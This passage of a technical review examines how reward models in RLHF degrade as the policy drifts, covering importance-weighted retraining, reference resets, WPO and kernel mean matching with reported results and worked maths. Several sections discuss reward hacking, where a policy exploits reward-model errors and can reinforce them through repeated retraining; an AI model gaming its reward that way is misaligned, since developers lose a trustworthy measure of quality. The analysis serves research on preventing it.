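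$$R_i(x,y) = r_i(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y \mid x)}$$

The standard penalty measures drift from $\pi_0$, where the first reward model is most accurate. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model weighted for $\pi_{i-1}$ is more accurate near that policy, so they measure drift from it instead.

### A demonstration in two dimensions

The paper's toy problem is the only experiment that uses the density ratios unmodified. The policy chooses a point in a square, and the true reward is a surface with many small peaks. The initial policy draws points from a normal distribution around the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.84 in each direction. The reward model is too small to reproduce all the peaks, so it is misspecified.

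Standard PPO stalled early. When PPO switched to a newly weighted reward model after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds. The reward model also ranked points near the current policy more accurately.

The initial and drifted policies overlap much more in this simulation than they do for text. If the policy narrows to a standard deviation of 0.2 around a point one unit from the centre, it is 2.6 nats from the initial policy, and the effective sample size is about 1/350 of the number of labelled pairs. A simulation can supply enough points to compensate for this loss. The language-model policies drifted by tens of nats, and at that distance hardly any labelled pairs would contribute to the estimate.

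### Results for summarization and chat

The summarization task used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The chat task used AlpacaFarm, a set of chatbot instructions, limited to short prompts and to responses of at most 106 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 278,496 response pairs from each initial policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Each trained reward model was the same size as its policy, except that the one for the largest policy had about a billion parameters.

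The policies came from Pythia and Qwen 2.5, two families of open language models. The main comparison is with PPO, or with GRPO for the largest policy. GRPO is a related algorithm that replaces the value network with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. The table also includes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), a weighted version of DPO. It reports win rates, the share of prompts for which the gold model scored the policy's response above the dataset's reference response.

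| Task and policy | Initial policy | DPO | WPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summarization, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
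| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM with three rounds beat every alternative in all six settings. The first row averages over three random seeds, while the other rows show single runs. In the first row, the standard deviations were 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for OCRM with three rounds, so the gap of 10.7 points is unlikely to be chance. The largest gain, 28.1 points for Pythia 2.8B, partly reflects a weak baseline, because PPO scored 17.5 points below DPO there. Ackermann and colleagues lacked the computing power to tune the penalty strength for every model and used a default value for both Pythia 1B and 2.8B. Reward Learning on Policy, which retrains the reward model on new responses with automatic labels, did worse than OCRM in all four settings where they tried it.

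A gold reward model may have quirks that a similar network learns easily. To check for this, they repeated the summarization experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, as both labeller and judge. During evaluation, it judged each pair of summaries in both orders, and inconsistent answers counted as ties. The win rate was 30.1% for the initial policy, 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% after two rounds of OCRM and 70.4% after three.

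Further rounds helped less. In one run with Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three rounds to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. OCRM also beat PPO with smaller preference datasets, though DPO and WPO beat both when labels were scarce. The policy's responses became slightly less varied. Among 20 responses to the same prompt, the average number of distinct meanings fell from 11.9 with PPO to 11.3 after three rounds.

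OCRM requires modestly more computation than PPO. On eight graphics processors, three rounds of OCRM took 653 minutes, 19% longer than the 549 minutes for PPO. Most of the time went into generating responses, and each new reward model added 52 minutes.

### How strong the weights were

All these language experiments used the settings described earlier, an exponent of 0.001 and a mixture parameter of 0.9, which keep the weights very close to one.

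In the earlier length example, the policy's average response grew from 100 words to 300. With an exponent of 0.001, the reward model would be fitted to responses averaging only 100.2 words. Lowering all the weights together also has almost no effect, because AdamW rescales the gradients. Only differences in weight between pairs matter, and these were at most a few per cent unless the log ratios differed by many tens of nats.

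Ackermann and colleagues accept that flattening introduces bias, but argue that the lower variance is worth it when data are limited. They also recommend the geometric mean over tokens as a guideline for the exponent, but the exponent they used was five to nine times smaller than this guideline implies.

They tested stronger weights too, in two-round runs with Pythia 1B:

| Exponent | Mixture parameter | Weight at a log ratio of −100 | Weight at a log ratio of 10 | Win rate |
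|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.002 | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.11 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 72.2% |
| PPO | | | | 64.4% |

Every setting beat PPO by 5.6 to 10.0 points, which Ackermann and colleagues take as evidence that the method is robust. But the results barely depend on the strength of the correction. An exponent 30 times larger gave a slightly lower win rate, and the weakest result came from a value in the middle. This is the pattern to expect if the improvement comes from something all five runs share and the differences between them are mostly noise. The noise is considerable, since two rounds with the default settings gave a win rate of 74.4% in this experiment and 68.6% in another.

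The language-model experiments also don't directly test whether weighting makes the reward model more accurate on the current policy's responses, as intended. Ackermann and colleagues show that it did so in the toy problem, but for the language models they report how good the policies were, not how accurately the retrained reward models ranked those policies' responses.

### Separating the parts of the method

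OCRM differs from PPO in three ways: it retrains the reward model with importance weights, moves the reference for the KL penalty, and resets the value network and optimizer. Ackermann and colleagues tested the last two changes separately while keeping the original reward model. Each result comes from one run with Pythia 1B.

| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
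| PPO with resets of the value network and optimizer | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference raised the win rate by 7.9 points without any change to the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues do not give the length of that run, so it is unclear how much retraining added. Two rounds of OCRM use 200,000 responses and three rounds use 300,000. If the run with the moving reference used 200,000, it should be compared with two rounds. In that case the new reward model added 1.1 points, and the moving reference accounts for 88% of the total gain over PPO. If the run used 300,000, the new reward models added 4.2 points, and the moving reference accounts for 65%.

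Even the remainder may not be due to the weights, because none of the reported runs retrained the reward model with equal weights. A second reward model can help just by making different mistakes from the first. Suppose each round reaches the best policy for its penalized objective. Combining the formulas for successive rounds gives

$$\pi_m(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \dots + r_m(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

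The final policy maximizes the average of the $m$ reward models, with a penalty of strength $\beta/m$. Errors caused by the order of the training data or the random starting values of the output layer differ between reward models, so they partly cancel in the average, with or without importance weights. Errors from the data itself do not cancel, because every round uses the same pairs.

The missing control is simple to run, since it only requires setting every weight to one while keeping the rounds, the moving reference and the resets. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, reliably detecting a 4-point effect would take about seven runs per condition, each with a different seed, and a 2-point effect would take about 25.

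The gain might also have a simpler explanation. In the formula, $\beta/m$ is a weaker penalty than $\beta$, so PPO might do as well with a smaller $\beta$ from the start. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training PPO with a range of penalty strengths. A strength of 0.03 gave a higher gold score than the default of 0.05, but no value matched OCRM, either in the best score or in the score at a given KL divergence. They did not tune the strength for OCRM, so the comparison favored PPO. The result rules out a weaker penalty as the full explanation, but it does not rule out the moving reference.

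### Reference resets with a fixed reward model

Researchers now call moving the KL reference a reference reset. ProRL, a method for training language models to reason, introduced the same step at about the same time to keep the penalty from outweighing the reward late in training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied resets on the same summarization task with the same gold model. They used GRPO, kept the reward model fixed and tuned the penalty separately for runs with and without resets. The last column of the table repeats the 2025 results for OCRM.

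| Policy | GRPO | GRPO with reference resets | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | |
| Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 89.6% |

For the two Pythia models, resets with the original reward model did at least as well as OCRM. A policy can therefore reach these win rates without a reweighted reward model, although the columns are not a controlled comparison because the algorithms, initial policies and tuning differ. The results also confirm that the earlier PPO baseline for Pythia 2.8B was weak, since tuned GRPO reached 68.5% against PPO's 47.3%.

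With Qwen 1.5B, OCRM reached 89.6%, about 7 points above tuned GRPO, while resets brought no improvement. Retraining the reward model may have helped here, but the OCRM figure comes from one run with a somewhat better initial policy.

Weakening the penalty did not reproduce the benefit of resets in 2026 either. Reducing $\beta$ in steps to match the formula above helped, but less than resets did. Two runs, one with resets and one without, used settings chosen to lead to the same best policy after several resets. At step 1,200, their reward-model scores were similar, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets. The path the policy takes therefore matters as well as the objective.

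Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward around the policy. After each reset in their 2026 experiments, the score rose quickly and the policy's gradient was large. Once the score levelled off, both the gradient and the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own responses shrank. The reward model had not changed, so the policy must have moved to responses on which the reward model was more accurate.

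They support this with a bound. Assume that true quality changes gradually, so that two responses within a small distance of each other differ in true reward by at most $a$. If the reward model scores such a pair more than $K$ apart, with $K > a$, it must be overconfident about which one people prefer. When a fraction $p$ of the policy's pairs are like this, the Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

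$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(a)\big)^2\,p$$

With $K = 3$, $a = 0.5$ and $p = 10\%$, the excess is at least 0.022. A policy at a flat maximum, where small changes to its parameters barely alter the score, should produce fewer such pairs. This link relies on the policy drawing continuous actions from a normal distribution, and a reward model can also be both flat and wrong.

This explanation fits another result from 2025. The theory calls for a new reward model after every update, but OCRM did better with longer rounds, and rounds of 10,000 responses were much worse than rounds of 100,000. At the time, Ackermann and colleagues attributed this to the value network, which was inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 responses after each reset. But longer intervals also worked better in the 2026 experiments, which used GRPO and so had no value network.

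Resets are not reliably better than an ordinary tuned KL penalty on other tasks. On AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters had a win rate of 17.4% with resets and 16.9% with the penalty. The corresponding win rates were 27.1% and 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.2% and 52.8% at 3 billion.

### Retraining in a loop

No independent replication of OCRM seems to have appeared. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, call its approach complementary to their own, but their analysis raises a concern about repeated retraining in general. When developers retrain a reward model on labelled responses from the current policy, the policy influences its own future scores. Standard algorithms ignore this influence and treat the reward model as fixed. In the paper's analysis and experiments,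 the policy can exploit an error in the reward model and fill the training data with responses that exploit it, which reinforces the error in the next reward model. The risk is greatest when the reward model is too simple to represent true quality.

Exact importance weighting would not avoid this problem, since the weighted loss on old pairs estimates the loss on new ones. A policy that drifts towards a certain kind of response would increase the weight of the old pairs that contain it. The outcome depends on the reward model's errors. In the earlier length example, repeated reweighting led the policy to the best length. When the weights are as flat as in OCRM's language experiments, the policy has almost no influence on the next reward model, so this kind of loop is unlikely.

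### Weighting by the current policy alone

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, had earlier proposed weights for DPO that do not need the initial policy's probabilities. DPO uses the fact that the best policy for a penalized objective determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when the loss compares two responses:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

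DPO also faces policy drift because its pairs come from a fixed dataset. To correct for it, Zhou and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by $\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the current policy. To derive this weight, they imagine repeatedly drawing a prompt from the dataset and two responses from the current policy, and keeping the pair with its label only if the dataset contains it. After many draws, each pair would appear in proportion to that product.

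This product leaves out the initial policy's probabilities, although the dataset already reflects them. In the two-reply example, 80 brief replies weighted 0.2 and 20 detailed replies weighted 0.8 have the same total weight, so detailed replies count for half of the data instead of the correct 80%. Ackermann and colleagues raise this objection but still consider WPO a reasonable choice when the source of the data is unknown.

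This was the situation in Zhou and colleagues' main experiments. They used about 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses came from GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models, so they could not compute density ratios. Their practical weight for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. The denominator is the average probability of a token that the policy samples at that point. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.82, and the response gets a factor of 1.10 for the likely token or 0.12 for the unlikely one. Typical responses from the current policy thus have weights near one, whether or not the initial policy would have produced them too.

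WPO outperformed DPO in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, who ran five seeds per method and measured length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Switching from DPO to WPO raised the win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The denominator contributed to the gain, since the Mistral model reached only 22.0% without it. A correction for drift should matter less when most of the candidate responses come from the initial policy itself. With such data, WPO's advantage over DPO shrank to 1.6 points for Llama, as expected, but was 4.1 points for Mistral, slightly more than before.

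A further test makes covariate shift a doubtful explanation for the gains. Zhou and colleagues weighted pairs by the rejected response alone and got about the same improvement as with both responses, while weighting by the preferred response alone was usually worse than plain DPO. The density ratio of a pair depends on both responses in the same way, so a correction for input shift should need both factors. DPO's loss lowers the probability of rejected responses, and WPO reduces this effect for those the policy would rarely produce anyway, which may explain part of the benefit.

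Ackermann and colleagues describe WPO as a consistent improvement on DPO, but it had the higher win rate in only three of their six settings. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) continue the research on weighting for these methods in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They apply importance sampling because policies trained directly on preferences can also deteriorate during training.

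## Kernel mean matching

Computing exact weights requires the probability that each policy assigns to each response. Ackermann and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, because extra preference data may come from other policies. Kernel mean matching needs only the labelled pairs and a sample of unlabelled pairs from the current policy. It weights the labelled pairs so that their average features match those of the unlabelled pairs. Nobody seems to have published a test of the method on reward models under policy drift, so the case for using it there rests on its theory and on results from other fields.

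### Kernels and mean embeddings

A feature map $\varphi$ turns an input into a list of numbers, and the mean embedding of a distribution is the average of $\varphi$ over its inputs. In the two-reply example, let $\varphi$ be (1, 0) for a brief reply and (0, 1) for a detailed one. The mean embedding is (0.8, 0.2) under the initial policy and (0.2, 0.8) under the current one. The only weights that turn the first into the second are 0.25 for brief replies and 4 for detailed ones, which are the density ratios.

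This works because each reply has its own feature. With coarser features, matching the means guarantees less. If the only feature is word count, many sets of weights give the right average length, but most of them fail to match the rest of the distribution. Adding the squared word count as a second feature also matches the spread of lengths.

A kernel makes it possible to use a very large number of features without listing them. It is a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are and equals the product $\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$ for some feature map. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which has infinitely many features:

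$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. On a bounded set of inputs the Gaussian kernel is universal, which means that combinations of its features can approximate any continuous function. Two different distributions then always have different mean embeddings. Suppose we find non-negative weights $\beta(x)$ that average one and satisfy

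$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\beta(x)\,\varphi(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\varphi(x)]$$

The reweighted old distribution has the same mean embedding as the new one, so the two distributions are identical and the weights $\beta$ must equal the density ratio. Huang, Smola and colleagues introduced kernel mean matching and stated this result in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*. The result requires the old distribution's support to contain the new one's.

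### The quadratic program

In practice there are only $m$ training inputs $x_i$ and $m'$ new inputs $x'_j$. The method minimizes the squared distance between the two sample means:

$$\left\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \beta_i\,\varphi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m'}\sum_j \varphi(x'_j)\right\|^2$$

Multiplying this out leaves only products of features, which the kernel supplies. Up to a constant and a scale factor, the problem becomes

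$$\min_\beta\ \frac12\sum_{i,j}\beta_i\beta_j K_{ij} - \sum_i \kappa_i\beta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\beta_i\le B,\qquad \left|\frac1m\sum_i\beta_i - 1\right|\le\epsilon$$

where $K_{ij} = k(x_i,x_j)$ and $\kappa_i = \frac{m}{m'}\sum_j k(x_i,x'_j)$. A training input that resembles many new inputs has a large $\kappa_i$, which raises its weight. The first sum penalizes large weights on several similar training inputs, because together they would overrepresent their region. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

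The bound $B$ limits each weight. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is needed because even the true density ratios don't average exactly one over a finite sample. Huang and colleagues recommend a tolerance on the order of $B/\sqrt m$. In their experiments, they set $B$ to 1,000 and $\epsilon$ to $1 - 1/\sqrt m$, which is very loose. With 175 training examples, the average weight could lie anywhere between 0.08 and 1.92.

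### Three responses worked by hand

Suppose the training data contain three responses, of 100, 200 and 300 words, and all the current policy's responses have 250 words. Let the kernel be $2^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the difference in length in hundreds of words. This is a Gaussian kernel with a convenient bandwidth. Then

$$K = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5 & 0.0625\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0.0625 & 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \kappa = (0.63,\ 2.52,\ 2.52)$$

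Without any constraints, the minimum is where $K\beta=\kappa$, which gives weights of −0.45, 1.96 and 1.57. Negative weights are not allowed, so we set the first to zero. If the weights must average exactly one, the other two add up to 3. The second sum in the objective is then fixed, and the first is

$$\tfrac12\big(\beta_2^2+\beta_3^2+\beta_2\beta_3\big) = \tfrac12\big(9-\beta_2\beta_3\big)$$

This is smallest when both weights are 1.5. Moving a little weight back to the 100-word response would raise the objective, so (0, 1.5, 1.5) is the solution. With a limit of $B=1.2$, the solution would be (0.6, 1.2, 1.2).

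The next table repeats the calculation as the policy writes longer responses, with no upper limit on the weights. The last column gives the remaining squared distance between the two means, which can't exceed 2.

| Length of new responses | Weight at 100 words | Weight at 200 words | Weight at 300 words | Effective sample size | Remaining squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.07 |
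| 300 words | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 400 words | 0.70 | 0 | 2.30 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| 500 words | 1.39 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 2.0 | 1.47 |

Past 300 words, the shortest response gains weight as the policy moves further away from it. No training response is now close to the new ones, so the $\kappa_i$ are small and the first sum dominates. Minimising that sum spreads the weight over responses that differ from one another. The effective sample size also rises again, although the data have become less relevant, and only the remaining distance shows this.

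### What the theory guarantees

Huang and colleagues bound the distance between the two sample means when the weights are the true density ratios. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for a kernel that never exceeds one, the distance is at most

$$\left(1+\sqrt{2\log\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{B^2}{m}+\frac{1}{m'}}$$

where $B$ is now the largest density ratio. The number of dimensions does not appear. With 278,496 pairs and $\delta$ at 5%, though, the bound exceeds the largest possible distance between two means, √2, once $B$ passes about 200, roughly the level at which Ackermann and colleagues' error bound becomes uninformative. The bound also doesn't show that the program will find the true ratios, only that they would match the means well.

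Kernel mean matching did well in its original experiments, which used much simpler data than text. One experiment fitted a straight-line model to data from a curved rule, much like the response-length example. Over 100 trials, the method's weights gave lower error than the exact density ratios. This is probably because the method adjusts its weights to the particular sample, which reduces the variance, while the exact ratios are correct for the whole distribution. On benchmark datasets with artificial selection bias, kernel mean matching always beat unweighted training and was the most accurate method in 13 of 23 experiments.

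Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, bound the error of a simpler task, estimating the average label on the new distribution. They assume covariate shift, a density ratio of at most $B$, labels between 0 and 1, a compact input space and a continuous kernel. The error then depends on the regression function $g(x)$, the average label for input $x$:

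- If $g$ belongs to the kernel's function space, meaning that it is a weighted combination of the kernel's features with finite norm, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Halving it takes four times as much data.
- If functions in that space approximate $g$ at a polynomial rate with smoothness parameter $\theta$, the error shrinks like $n^{-\theta/(2(\theta+2))}$. With $\theta=2$, halving it takes 16 times as much data.
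- If the approximation improves only logarithmically, so does the estimate, as a power of $1/\log n$. With a power of one, halving the error means squaring the size of the dataset, from 278,496 pairs to 78 billion.

The last case can arise with the popular Gaussian kernel when $g$ is not infinitely smooth. Labellers' preferences could easily lack this smoothness, since a single wrong digit can make a good answer bad.

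Yu and Szepesvári suggest using the estimate to rank classifiers on new data without new labels. A developer could do the same with reward models, by recording whether each one ranks a held-out pair correctly and averaging the results with kernel weights. In the best case above, the bound on the error is

$$\big(1+2\|g\|\big)\sqrt{2\left(\frac{B^2}{n_{\text{old}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\right)\log\frac{6}{\delta}}$$

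for a kernel of at most one. For a reward model with 70% accuracy, the norm $\|g\|$ is at least 0.7. Even with 278,496 held-out pairs and $\delta$ at 5%, the bound is then at least 14 percentage points when $B$ is 10, and at least 100 points when $B$ is 72. Drift of 2.2 nats per response pushes $B$ above that level. None of these results covers a reward model trained with the weights.

When $g$ belongs to the kernel's function space, weights that exactly match the means give the right average label even if they are not the density ratios. A kernel for responses therefore needs to capture only those differences between two policies that affect the labels.

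### Choosing a kernel for responses

A kernel on raw text compares words or character sequences, so it matches how often the two policies use particular phrases. It would detect a new stock greeting or a change in vocabulary. But it assigns low similarity to two paraphrases and almost the maximum to "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe".

General-purpose embeddings, which language models produce to represent the meaning of a text, handle paraphrases better. But they mainly match topic and style, and can miss properties the embedding model wasn't trained to encode, such as whether a proof has a gap or a cited source exists. If the current policy cites nonexistent sources more often than the initial policy but writes in the same style, the weights may barely change.

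A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of its last-layer features, so matching the means of these features gives the reweighted old responses the same average score as the current policy's responses. This is of limited use, because we can calculate that average directly. A kernel on these features would also miss any quality that the reward model has learned to ignore, and the model is most likely to be wrong about those qualities. For example, if the model represents real and invented sources identically, no weights based on its last layer can favour the pairs that would correct it.

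All three kernels need the prompt as well as the responses. Otherwise the weights could match the overall mix of long and short answers without correcting for the policy now giving long answers to simple questions. The order of the two responses must also be independent of the label. The kernels can't use the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, which is the difference used in the Bradley-Terry loss, because nobody has labelled the current policy's pairs.

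### When all distances look alike

Embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, and the distances between them tend to be nearly equal. Suppose an embedding has $d$ independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution. The squared distance between two random embeddings has a mean of $2d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is therefore $\sqrt{2/d}$, which falls towards zero as $d$ grows.

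| Dimensions | Relative variation of squared distance | Typical kernel value, bandwidth of 1 | Kernel values within one standard deviation, bandwidth of √d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.14 | 0.14 to 1 |
| 64 | 18% | 10⁻²⁸ | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| 4,096 | 2.2% | 10⁻¹⁷⁷⁹ | 0.36 to 0.38 |

With a narrow bandwidth, every response resembles only itself. With a bandwidth that suits the typical distance, every response resembles every other about equally. To see what this does to the weights, let all similarities between different responses equal a constant $c$, including those between old and new responses. If the weights average one, the objective reduces to

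$$\frac{1-c}{2}\sum_i\beta_i^2 + \text{constant}$$

Equal weights minimize this for any $c$ below one, so the method makes no correction, however far the policy has moved.

Real similarities are never exactly equal, and the small differences between them carry some information. But with a wide bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel is almost linear, so the program can do little more than match the average embedding. It loses the finer detail that lets a universal kernel recover the density ratio. The coordinates of real embeddings are correlated, which makes the problem milder than the table suggests, but developers would need to check this for each embedding.

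The remaining distance revealed the problem in the three-response example, but it doesn't here. If $c$ is zero, equal weights leave a squared distance of $1/m+1/m'$ whatever the two distributions are. With 278,496 old pairs and 10,000 new ones, that is about 0.0001, which looks like a nearly perfect match even if the samples have nothing in common. A bound that doesn't depend on the dimension doesn't solve this, since useless weights can satisfy it too. Similarly, Lu and colleagues point out that for all methods that first estimate weights and then train with them, estimation is hard for complex, high-dimensional data, and its errors carry over into the trained model.

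### Computing the weights again and again

The matrix $K$ has a row and a column for each training input, so Ackermann and colleagues' 278,496 pairs would produce 78 billion entries, or about 310 gigabytes at four bytes each. $K$ is symmetric, so storing each repeated entry once halves this. Developers can also use a random subset of the pairs or an approximate kernel, though this loses some accuracy. Calculating exact weights from token probabilities is quick by comparison, so kernel mean matching makes most sense when those probabilities are unavailable.

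The quadratic program computes one weight for each training pair but doesn't give a formula for weighting other pairs. If developers add labelled pairs, they have to solve the program again. They also can't choose the kernel bandwidth by testing the weights on held-out pairs, because those pairs have no weights.

When the policy changes, the similarities to its responses change too, so developers need a new sample, new values of $\kappa_i$ and a new solution. The matrix $K$ stays the same if the embedding is fixed, but if the embedding is the reward model's own last layer, $K$ changes every time the reward model is retrained. Repeating these steps might be manageable for a method with two or three rounds, but hardly after every policy update.

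### Leaving out responses without overlap

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) addresses missing overlap by allowing the program to exclude some new inputs. The paper is about conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The size of the sets depends on a model's errors on calibration data, so the actual probability can differ from the chosen one when new inputs are unlike that data.

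Their selective version gives each new input $x'_j$ its own weight $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1 and minimizes

$$\left\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\beta_i\,\varphi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m'}\sum_j\alpha_j\,\varphi(x'_j)\right\|^2$$

The $\alpha_j$ must average at least 0.5, and the two sets of weights must have nearly equal averages. New inputs unlike any calibration data tend to receive an $\alpha_j$ near zero. The method discards inputs with $\alpha_j$ below 0.2 and then runs ordinary kernel mean matching on the rest.

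Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested this on five datasets for predicting properties of molecules, such as toxicity. The test set contained the 15% of molecules furthest from the average one. They computed the kernel on the 64 features in the last hidden layer of the prediction network, capped weights at 30, and averaged results over five runs. The table shows the average gap between the intended and actual probability that a prediction set contains the right label.

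| Dataset | No weights | Weights from a classifier | Kernel mean matching | Selective version | Test molecules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 71% |
| Tox21 | 0.409 | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.015 | 58% |
| BBB-Martins | 0.424 | 0.396 | 0.319 | 0.213 | 60% |
| hERG | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 77% |
| HIV | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.087 | 0.013 | 62% |

Ordinary kernel mean matching beat the classifier's weights on four of the five datasets, which suggests that a kernel built on a network's last layer can work at 64 dimensions. The selective version had the smallest gap on every dataset, but its guarantee applies only to the molecules it keeps, so part of its advantage probably comes from discarding the hardest ones. On BBB-Martins, its gap was still 21 percentage points after it discarded 40% of the molecules.

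The optimization took between 6 and 50 minutes on ordinary processors. The largest calibration set had 6,169 molecules, so a kernel matrix for 278,496 preference pairs would have about 2,000 times as many entries.

A conformal predictor can decline to make a prediction for an unfamiliar molecule, but reinforcement learning requires a score for every response the policy generates. The excluded responses would also be those furthest from the training data, where the reward model most needs correcting. The $\alpha_j$ could still help decide which responses to send to labellers.

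### Matching whole datasets

Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training*, bring kernel mean matching to language models, but for a different purpose. They want to decide which extra datasets a developer should acquire to improve a model at a target task. Each dataset has an average gradient $g_i$, the direction in which training on it would change the model. The method looks for a combination of these that matches the target task's gradient:

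$$\min_w\ \Big\|\sum_i w_i\,g_i - \lambda\,g_{\text{target}}\Big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i|w_i|\le k$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant and $k$ is the number of datasets the developer can afford. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1), two datasets both have the gradient (1, 0.1), and a third has (0, 1). Scoring each dataset separately by its product with the target gives 1.1, 1.1 and 1, so a developer who can afford two would choose the duplicates. Matching them jointly allows weights of 1, 0 and 0.9, which reproduce the target exactly.

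The matrix is small because it has one row per dataset instead of one per example. In their main tests, Zeng and colleagues added the matching step to two existing methods of scoring datasets. On mathematics problems in Thai, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 39.2% to 41.6% with one method and from 39.6% to 40.4% with the other, using the best number of datasets in each case. Gains on Danish general-knowledge questions were about 0.1 points. In an instruction-following test, they chose datasets with a 1-billion-parameter model and used them to train four models of up to 70 billion parameters, which gained between 0.4 and 2.0 points.

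They also trained a model on each of the 56 possible sets of three languages out of eight, to see how well the scores predicted the benefit for Danish. Adding matching to the better of the two scoring methods raised the rank correlation from 0.18 to 0.40. The improvements are mostly modest, but matching adds almost no computation.

These weights can be negative, to mark harmful datasets, so they are not density ratios and do not correct for covariate shift. A developer with preference data from several older policies could still use the approach to decide how much weight to give each source. However, the target gradient would have to come from the reward model's loss on the current policy's pairs, which requires labels. The approach therefore loses the main advantage of kernel mean matching, which is that the new data can be unlabelled.

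## Estimating density ratios from samples

Kernel mean matching produces one weight for each labelled pair. Density-ratio estimation instead fits a function that returns the ratio for any response, using only samples from the two distributions. The simplest version trains a classifier to distinguish new responses from old ones. This works when the policies are fairly similar, and later methods extend it to larger drift. But even the exact ratio varies widely across responses after a few nats of drift, so better estimation cannot recover the effective sample size lost to weighting.

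### When developers need an estimate

A developer who can run both policies can calculate the exact ratio, so an estimate would only add error. Estimation is necessary when some of the probabilities are unavailable, most obviously for preference data of unknown origin. If the data come from several known sources, a single missing model or human writer prevents the exact calculation.

Prompts raise the same problem, because nobody knows the probability that a customer will send a particular request. If only the prompt distribution is unknown, developers need to estimate only the prompt ratio, which they can multiply by the exact ratio for the responses.

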